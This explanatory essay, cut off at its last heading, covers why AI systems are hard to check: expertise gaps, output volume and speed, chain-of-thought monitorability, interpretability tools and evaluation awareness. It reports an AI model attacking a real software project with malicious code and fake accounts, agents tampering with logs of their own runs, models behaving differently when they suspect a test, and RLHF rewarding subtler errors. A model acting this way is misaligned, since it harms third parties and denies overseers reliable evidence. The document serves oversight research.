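# Why expertise, scale and speed make AI systems hard for people to check

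## What it means to check an AI system

Checking an AI system means finding out whether its output or conduct is correct and acceptable. For example, a programmer runs code that a chatbot wrote, or a radiologist looks again at a scan that software has flagged. Checking matters because AI systems make mistakes, and because companies increasingly let them act on real accounts and computers without a person approving each step. It is also getting harder, because many systems have more expertise in a subject than their users, their developers trained them on more text than anyone could read, and they work fast, often in many copies at once.

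The core of an AI system is a model, a large mathematical function that takes in text, images or sound and produces more of it. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model's predictions fit a very large set of examples. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can tell how the model will behave just by reading them. Models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in text called a chain of thought.

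An agent is a model that acts in steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It might open a file, run a program, read the result and choose its next step. A run is one stretch of this work by one copy of a model, from its instructions to its last action. A transcript is the stored record of a run, including everything the model read, wrote and did.

A deployment is a model put to work in a particular setting, with its own instructions, tools, permissions and memory. The setting can matter as much as the model's weights. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over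 $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Someone who had checked the system only at Anthropic would have learned little about how it would behave at the newspaper.

### Output, transcript and internals

The output is the easiest thing to examine and usually what the user wants, but sound and unsound work can produce output that looks the same. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of people who program with AI help, describes several faults that did not show when the program was run. Some software packages were out of date, two halves of a program had come to rely on conflicting assumptions about each other, and one repair had silently disabled the code that screens incoming data. Only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught the faults, and one said they had skipped a careful review because of a confidently worded summary. These are participants' own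 accounts, so they illustrate what kinds of faults can be missed but not how often this happens.

The transcript shows how the output was produced. A reader may find that an agent deleted a failing test instead of fixing the fault, or opened files it should not have, even though the finished product looks fine. But a transcript records only what the model wrote and did, not everything it computed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A harmless-looking chain of thought from one of these newer models is therefore weaker reassurance than one from its predecessors, though the transcript still records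 the model's actions.

The remaining option is to examine the model itself, through its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while it processes a text. These could reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Anyone who has the weights can record the activations, but interpreting them is hard. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work by splitting them into parts that a person can interpret. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including tools that monitor activations directly. Even a perfect tool of this kind would not show whether the model's conclusions are true. It might show that a model had diagnosed a patient with a brain haemorrhage, but confirming the diagnosis would take evidence about the patient.

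The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses slightly different categories in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which rests partly on 25 expert interviews. It distinguishes internal activations, chain of thought, external actions and the messages that agents send each other. A complete set of transcripts would contain all of these except the activations. AISI concludes that existing methods largely work for today's systems, but that they depend on features developers could lose, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game tests. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. The experts disagreed about one of the most serious, a move to models that reason entirely in their internal state.

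### Checking without understanding

A person can check a finished sudoku by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. A child can do this in a few minutes without knowing how the solver found the answer. Understanding the solution means being able to explain why, for example, the corner square must contain a 7. Checking does not always require that understanding, and computer-checked mathematical proofs rely on the same fact on a much larger scale.

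Sudoku is easy to check because its rules are complete, so any grid that obeys them and keeps the clues is right. Little of the work that people give to AI systems is like that. People can check this work without understanding how the system produced it, but they usually need to understand the subject. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use the example of a tool that examines head scans for bleeding and gives each a probability. A radiologist can correct the tool's report without knowing how it calculated the probability, but has to know what a haemorrhage looks like. Someone without that training could not check the report, however long they looked at the scan.

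Explanations matter again once something has gone wrong. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to take it. Someone who knows only that an answer is wrong can discard it, but to repair the system or predict which other answers will be wrong, they need some idea of why it is wrong.

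### What makes checking harder

The expertise gap is the difference between what an AI system knows about a task and what the person checking it knows. Giving the checker more time does not reliably close this gap. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a review of training models on people's ratings of their outputs, treats simple mistakes from a lack of time, attention or care as tractable. It separately lists cases where people have perfect information and plenty of time but still give poor ratings because the material is hard to judge.

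Training data that goes beyond any person's experience also makes a model hard to check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) considers a model that gives medical advice. Such a model has memorized far more medical research than any one clinician, but also a great deal of inaccurate, dated or debunked material and uninformed social media posts. A good doctor could judge any single answer, but could not survey all the material behind it to foresee where the model will be excellent and where it will repeat a discredited study.

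Fast, parallel work is also hard to check. A model writes faster than a person reads, and its operator can run as many copies as the budget allows. If a hundred copies each produce ten minutes' worth of reading in an hour, one person needs more than sixteen hours to read it all. Some developers are planning for work at this scale. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a ladder of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. On the step called "AI-native", hundreds to thousands of agents run while people "monitor by exception", which means they look only when something seems wrong. Cherny placed Anthropic one step below that and pushing towards it.

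### Where the concern came from

The worry about speed predates these systems; the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it when computers were learning to play checkers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can escape people's control by acting faster than they do, even if it is no more intelligent. People may not understand what it did until long after it has finished, when their criticism no longer helps. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

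The classic version of this argument is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Alarms can take over that part of the job. But a computer with fully specified rules decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria, so no operator can check in real time that it is following the rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall, and if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how far that judgment can be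 relied on. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and added that the operator's skills fade with disuse.

Bainbridge observed that if people must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even where that is less efficient. This argument applies only partly to AI agents, because code can be held in a queue until somebody reads it, while a chemical reaction continues whether or not its supervisor is keeping up. For work that can wait, the length of the queue matters more than how quickly anyone reacts.

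*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight", which originally meant the problem of getting safe behaviour from an AI system with a limited amount of careful human judgment. For example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so designers use quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can pass both checks by sweeping the mess under the rug.

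Amodei and colleagues turned this into a learning problem in which an agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but is scored on all of them. They proposed starting with very simple control tasks, revealing the reward in a random 10 percent of episodes, and testing whether the agent could learn nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward in every episode. In the robot example, the owner can understand everything the robot does and would see the dirt by lifting the rug.

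Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis from the resources that human judgment requires to its quality. They used "scalable oversight" to mean supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. To study this before such systems existed, they used a design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021 and called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end.

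For a first trial, the researchers used existing answer keys in place of experts, with two groups of five people and 100 questions per group. One group answered specialized exam questions, and the other answered questions about a story of some 5,000 words under a five-minute limit. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, and the researchers left out one person from each group who had done too well unaided for the design to make sense. Any educated reader could answer the story questions given the 15 to 30 minutes it takes to read the story. The researchers created the participants' disadvantage by limiting their time, so even under the new definition, half the experiment tested something like the old problem.

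Later writers have kept both senses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the term by limited resources and bandwidth. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, traces it to the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

### Which pressure binds first

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm people long before any of it becomes too hard for experts to understand. Their evidence comes from public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183 percent. Meanwhile, human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36 percent of their earlier level where there were traces of AI use, and to 46 percent where there were none. Bodkin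 and colleagues want AI developers to test whether their staff can explain the work they approve.

Comments are a rough measure of attention, and they fell steeply even where no AI use was visible. AI may have written some of that code too, since the traces catch only part of it, but there could also be other causes. The figures are consistent with the claim that reviewers are short of time, but they don't measure how close AI systems are to producing work that experts couldn't follow even with enough time.

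Bodkin and colleagues say their concern departs from research on scalable oversight, which they say anticipated output beyond human comprehension. That description fits the 2022 definition of scalable oversight better than the original, because Amodei and colleagues had already warned that an agent might take too many actions for people to oversee, or act too fast for people to judge.

The claim is also about experts, and it is plausible for them. An engineer at an AI company could probably follow most of the changes that agents make, given enough time. For a patient who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together, lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle than lack of time. The patient could spend a whole evening checking one short answer and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

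## Why a single deployment is already hard to understand

Even an expert with plenty of time and only one run to study may be unable to say why an AI system acted as it did. A case from July 2026 gives some idea of the work involved in finding out. UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case the model attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attack did no real-world harm.

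Anyone who read the transcript could tell that this was unacceptable, but explaining it took much longer. AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published their findings on 23 October, about three months after the incident. AISI's researchers rebuilt the exercise, ran models in it and asked them what it permitted. Anthropic's researchers examined the main transcript closely and then eight others. They also had the model's weights, which most companies that deploy a model never see.

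### Why people cannot read weights like program code

In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace a decision to a line of code. If a bank's program refuses a transfer, the engineer can search the code for the refusal message and find the rule that triggers it, such as one requiring a second signature for transfers over £10,000. A person wrote that rule for a reason, and an engineer can change it by editing the line.

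A model's weights contain no such lines. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. All of this is arithmetic that anyone with the weights can repeat on a computer.

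A single weight can't be interpreted by itself. In the simplest kind of network, you could multiply everything leading into one unit by ten, divide everything leading out of it by ten, and get exactly the same answers. A reader therefore can't learn anything from whether a particular weight is 0.3 or 3 without knowing what the rest of the network does with the result.

Individual units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. The model's file doesn't label these concepts, and some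 may not match any that people have.

### The same weights in different settings

Even someone who understood a model's weights perfectly would need to know more to explain its behavior in a deployment. The model calculates each new token from all the text in its context, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool results and any notes in its memory, so a change to any of these changes the calculation. The software around the model also usually picks each token partly at random, following the model's probabilities, so two runs with identical instructions can diverge at one word and end up very different.

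AISI's exercise shows how much runs can differ. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. A full explanation would have to cover the other 34 runs and the test conditions. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

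Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents that look similar, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during exercises built by an outside partner. In these incidents, the instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An investigator who studied only the model would have missed that the deployment had given it a false belief. This doesn't excuse the models, because Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

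To find out which part of a setting mattered, an investigator can change one detail and run the model again. Each version of the setting needs many runs because results vary by chance. Details can also matter in combination, and ten details with two options each make 1,024 possible settings, so investigators have to guess which few are worth trying.

Memory complicates this further, because an agent may act in March on a note it wrote in January. People can read that note, but *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the full report on AISI's expert interviews, points out that while today's systems store memories as text, future ones might store them as lists of numbers or keep changing their weights between sessions. An investigator might then be unable to reconstruct what information the system had when it acted, or even to run the same model again.

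### Behavioural tests and test awareness

The most direct way to learn how a model behaves is to put it in a situation and watch. This requires no theory of how the model works, and anyone can understand the result. The main drawback is the number of runs it takes. Someone who read one of AISI's 43 runs at random would have had a 79 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and someone who read five would still have had a 29 percent chance. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs.

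More test runs don't help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as an invented company or an implausibly easy chance to misbehave. A model's recognition that it may be under evaluation is called test awareness. A model that behaves well only when it notices these clues will pass the test and then behave worse in use. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that test awareness was already threatening the validity of some tests of whether models behave as intended.

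By December, the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 had reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

The 96 percent figure counts runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was in a test. It does not show how often the model concluded that it was, or changed its conduct as a result. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing this. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activations connect test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36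 percent for three earlier Claude models.

A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that even this leaves out the most useful information, which is how much the awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour. If a model acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test, testers can trust what they see. Anthropic asks for this consistency in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. To check for it, testers would need to compare how a model behaves in the same situation when it is more and less suspicious that it is being tested.

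The July incident suggests that test awareness does not always make a model look better than it is. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Its belief that nothing was real accompanied worse behaviour. Such a test might make the model look more dangerous than it is, since it might never attack people it believed to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting the bad behaviour as important evidence. The original incident shows why, because the model was wrong about who was real.

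The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave give any meaningful evidence. If these scenarios don't, a developer deciding whether to release a model loses one of its main sources of information.

### What the chain of thought can show

Reading a model's written reasoning is often the quickest way to find out what it was trying to do, because the reasoning is in ordinary language and the model has already produced it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. On those problems, the written steps are part of the computation, so a reader sees at least some of it. The paper also warns that this advantage is imperfect and might not last.

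Measurements support the claim that a model's chain of thought is useful for monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading it caught more misbehaviour than watching actions alone in practical settings, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result from the evaluation group METR in which access to the reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52 to 80 percent. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues add that written reasoning is some of the most effective evidence for convincing decision-makers that they need to act.

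*Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that helps someone detect misbehaviour from faithful reasoning, which accurately reflects the calculation behind the model's behaviour. Current evidence does not establish that chains of thought are faithful in this sense, so a reader who correctly spots a problem may still misidentify its cause.

The July incident shows how hard it can be to tell why a model attacked. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, which suggests it attacked because it thought nobody would be hurt. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications for this belief were invalid. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. In another replay, AISI told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall.

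If the belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have made them rarer. The model may not have believed the correction, or it may have chosen the attack for other reasons and used the talk of simulation to rationalise it. The replays don't show which is true, but they make it hard to accept the written reason as a complete explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

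Another limit is that models now write down less of what they work out. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. The best model it had tested earlier solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网科技 reported. These times are estimates of difficulty for a person, not measurements of how long the model took. The results weaken Korbak and colleagues' argument because it applies only to problems a model cannot solve without writing, and far fewer of those remain.

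The developers say much the same. Before reporting the decline in Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this could change. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind, which called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but said its reasoning was still legible and informative.

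Some of the people who most need to see a model's chain of thought can't. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI deliberately gives outside users only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text. A hospital or bank that deploys a model may therefore have to investigate an error using only a summary, even though the developer has the full text.

### What actions can show

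An agent's actions are firmer evidence than its reasoning because the actions are what affect the world. If an agent deletes a customer database, the deletion appears in its command log, whatever the model wrote beforehand. The log is easy to collect, and easy to read when an action is plainly wrong. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe monitoring actions as a minimum for oversight that is not sufficient on its own.

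A list of actions is not enough when the same action could be innocent or harmful. Programmers submit code to other people's projects every day. To recognize that a submission is an attack, a reader has to understand what the code does, and perhaps how it would behave once installed. If the code contains a fault that lets intruders in, the reader also has to judge whether the fault was deliberate, which a list of actions rarely shows.

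The log also has to be complete. OpenAI reported that Astra agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, so developers need to keep the records where the agent cannot change them. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully altered its reasoning.

Actions reveal little about motive, but whether this matters depends on what the evidence is for. A company that only wants to prevent harm can block or undo a suspicious action without knowing the reason for it. The experts in AISI's study disagreed about whether such measures would be enough. If they are, a developer needs less proof before release that its model can be trusted.

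### Features and circuits

A model's chain of thought and actions may not show why it behaved as it did, so researchers have also looked for the cause in its activations. The most ambitious attempts try to reconstruct the calculation behind an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies circuit tracing, Anthropic's method for doing this, to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

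The method starts with features, which are patterns in the model's activations that each correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. The model's own units mix many concepts, so the researchers trained a second network, with 30 million units, to imitate part of the model's calculation. The training penalised this network for using many units at once, so only a few are active on any given token, and each tends to stand for one thing. Researchers label a unit by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. If these mention Houston, Austin and the Alamo, the label might be "Texas".

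They then choose a prompt and trace how the model reaches its answer. For an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they recorded which features were active and calculated how much each contributed to later features and to the final answer. They drew these contributions as arrows in a diagram, then simplified it by dropping the weakest arrows and grouping similar features by hand. In the diagram, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" combined with "capital" led to "Austin".

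A diagram like this is a hypothesis until somebody tests it. The researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento", as expected from the diagram. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story because it shows that changing the supposed cause changes the result.

The same work showed that a model's description of its own method can differ greatly from what it does. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. The diagram showed one pathway estimating the sum and another working out its last digit, with no carrying step. Claude gave its description after it had answered, so the example does not show that reasoning written beforehand is equally unreliable.

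Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding a circuit-tracing diagram took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. The diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even these diagrams captured only part of the calculation, because the second network imitates the model imperfectly and the method does not explain why the model attends to one earlier word and ignores another.

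If 50 words take two hours to analyze, an agent run with a 50,000-word transcript would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. This rough estimate assumes that the effort grows only in proportion to the length and that every part of the run can be explained. It applies to the method used in 2025, and better tools have appeared since.

### Turning activations into text

Later tools, such as the Jacobian lens, are designed to give a readable account of what the activations represent at a given moment, which is faster than producing the complete diagram. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input is altered slightly. For each layer of the model, the lens averages these tables over many positions in text. It then uses the average as a fixed formula for turning that layer's activations into a list of words.

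In the Dallas example, a good lens would produce "Texas" from the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Some positions in the text give noisy tables that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into groups, calculates a separate table for each and mostly discards those that give poor results. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They present this as an early, informal result.

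Because the lens is a fixed formula, a computer can apply it to a whole run without hours of human work on each prompt. But its output falls far short of an explanation. If the word "simulation" appears, the model may have concluded that it is in a simulation, considered the idea and rejected it, or just been processing a sentence that contains the word. An investigator still has to work out which, without a known correct answer to check against. Researchers can test the lens on questions where they already know the intermediate step, but they most need it for questions where they don't know that step.

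A simpler tool, the linear probe, detects one property at a time. Researchers collect a model's activations on examples with and without some property, such as deception, and fit a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two groups. The sum then scores new text for that property. Probes need so little compute that some developers have started to use them in products. But a probe can detect only the property researchers chose in advance, and it may fail on cases unlike the examples used to fit it.

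In December 2026, Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team changed direction partly because it increasingly needed to investigate incidents, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

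A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring whether its methods help, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two leading teams made the same choice, which suggests that a full explanation of a large model is still some way off. This doesn't show that one is impossible, since both teams also had practical reasons to want results sooner.

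### How long the evidence will last

AISI's conclusion that existing techniques largely work was about the AI systems of May 2026. Jordan Taylor, the lead author of *Loss of Oversight*, personally described the state of oversight as "not great, not terrible" and added that researchers might be working in "easy-mode" compared with what was to come. The report rated each way oversight could degrade by how likely it was and how much damage it would do in the period before AI systems fully automate AI research.

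Several of these declines could happen together. If a model reasons less in text, for instance, investigators have to rely more on its actions and activations, while models' awareness of being tested is making behavioural tests less informative. AISI also warned that some of these declines could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely measure many of the properties that oversight relies on.

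AISI then began measuring some of these properties itself, in its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the resulting report, concludes that many of them are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The figures for test awareness and unwritten mathematics come from this work. AISI also found that recent models have more control over what they write in their reasoning, but only in tests that explicitly told them to use that control. The report gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

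Monitoring still has a role after the December results, though a narrower one. AISI considers it useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, and sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. In May, AISI judged that methods for examining activations, the obvious fallback, were too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. Some experts had more hope for training models to be honest about their own conduct, and thought that with enough effort this could become central to oversight. They disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use, which is again hard to test because models may recognise that they are being tested.

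## When the system knows more than the person checking it

Most people who use an AI system only want to know whether its answer is right. How hard that is to check depends on the task as well as the system. A schoolchild can confirm some answers from a system far more capable than they are. Other answers need a checker who could have done the work themselves, and some take a laboratory or several years to confirm.

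### When checking is easier than producing

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone looking for them by hand could divide by each prime in turn and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone who already has the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get longer, and much of the encryption on the internet relies on it.

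A fixed procedure settles whether a finished sudoku is correct, a proof written for a computer to check is valid, a school timetable has no clashes, or a password opens a file.

Many quick tests can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. A program that crashes when someone enters 29 February has a fault, but one that handles twenty unusual dates without crashing may still crash on the twenty-first. Similarly, a lawyer can confirm in a minute that a contract contains the clause an AI system quoted, but has to read the rest of the contract to confirm that nothing overrides it.

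### Answers that only an expert can check

Omissions are especially hard for a non-expert to notice. In one task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of test tasks in professional tax work, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly answered that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that an owner must usually have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale, so Anna could lose the tax break if the sale slipped past around the end of August 2027.

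Anna could check the agent's conclusion about each date and find it correct. To notice the missing deadline, she would have to know what a good answer contains, which is what she was asking the agent to tell her. A tax adviser could spot the omission in far less time than it would take to prepare the advice, but both tasks require the same training.

Looking things up helps less than one might expect. For *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023), specialists wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65 percent correctly. People who had or were studying for doctorates in other fields answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on the average question.

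Each question listed the right answer among four options, so their task was close to checking. The gap is probably wider than it would be for everyday questions, because Rein and colleagues paid the writers extra for questions that outsiders got wrong. Leading AI models have since passed the specialists' score, so they can answer questions of this kind better than most people who might check their answers.

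### Answers that need an experiment or time

Sometimes even the best expert cannot tell whether an AI system's output is right just by looking at it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced laboratory tests of proteins that its general-purpose models had helped design. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that, in the main test, GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, very small proteins meant to grip a chosen spot on a larger one. It worked out their three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test.

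A partner company, Onava, tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9 percent) showed evidence of binding to their targets. All 322 had already passed a selection step that used specialised software, yet 89 percent showed no such evidence. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the 10.9 percent with a 19 percent success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

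A second round of tests gave much higher rates. GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound their targets. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound. The models were altering proteins that already worked, which is easier than starting from nothing.

Even an 11 percent success rate can be useful when testing is cheap. If each design had an independent 10.9 percent chance of binding, testing only about 26 would give a laboratory a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that worked. Testing rules out the failures, so nobody has to spot them in advance. The same success rate would be useless for medical advice, because each patient follows the advice they get.

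Computer scores are a poor substitute for laboratory tests. In a computer-only test of whether protein designs keep a required structure, 43.7 percent of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model passed, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. But OpenAI warned when writing about an earlier protein model that such tests are "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether a better score means more useful proteins.

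Binding is also only the first thing a drug has to do, and finding out whether it is safe and effective in people takes years of trials. Some questions can't be tested with a proper experiment. A central bank, for example, cannot try two interest rates over the same year and compare the results.

### What a reviewer lets through

When work depends on expert judgment, reviewers will accept some wrong answers. Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 60 are correct. One reviewer accepts 90 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. A second reviewer, who knows less about the subject, also accepts 90 percent of the correct answers but accepts 70 percent of the wrong ones.

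| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| First reviewer | 54 | 16 | 23% |
| Second reviewer | 54 | 28 | 34% |

The second reviewer looks at every answer and rejects 18, yet the accepted answers are only slightly better than the unreviewed ones. A manager who saw only approval rates might think this batch was better, since 82 answers passed instead of 70.

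In general, if a share *p* of the answers is correct, and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of correct answers and *b* of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Review multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct answers by *b*/*a*, so being strict doesn't help unless the reviewer can tell wrong answers from correct ones. Someone who rejects half the answers at random is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a correct one, so *a* equals *b* and the ratio stays the same.

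A more accurate system can make up for a weaker reviewer. If 95 of the 100 answers were correct, the second reviewer would accept about 89, and only 4 percent of those would be wrong. Nearly all of that low error rate comes from the system, because only 5 percent of the answers would have been wrong without any review.

### How training on approval changes the errors

The example so far assumes that the system makes the same errors whoever reviews them, but developers often use people's approval to train the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then adjusts the first model to produce more of what the reward model scores highly. If people tend to miss certain mistakes, the reward model will learn to give high scores to outputs that contain them.

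Suppose 20 of the 40 wrong answers contain obvious mistakes and 20 contain subtle ones, and the first reviewer accepts 10 percent of the obvious group and 70 percent of the subtle group. That gives the 16 in the table. Correcting an obvious mistake raises an answer's chance of approval from 10 to 90 percent. Replacing it with a subtle mistake raises the chance from 10 to 70 percent, a gain three quarters as large.

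If the model can learn to answer the questions correctly, rewarding approved answers still favours doing so. If it can't, it can gain more approval only by making its mistakes subtler. Suppose all 20 obvious mistakes become subtle. The model still gets 60 answers right, but the same reviewer now accepts 82 answers, 34 percent of which are wrong, and so does no better than the weaker reviewer.

This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the conditions under which preference data bias the reward and so shift a model's behaviour, in this case towards telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy).

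### Testing this on people

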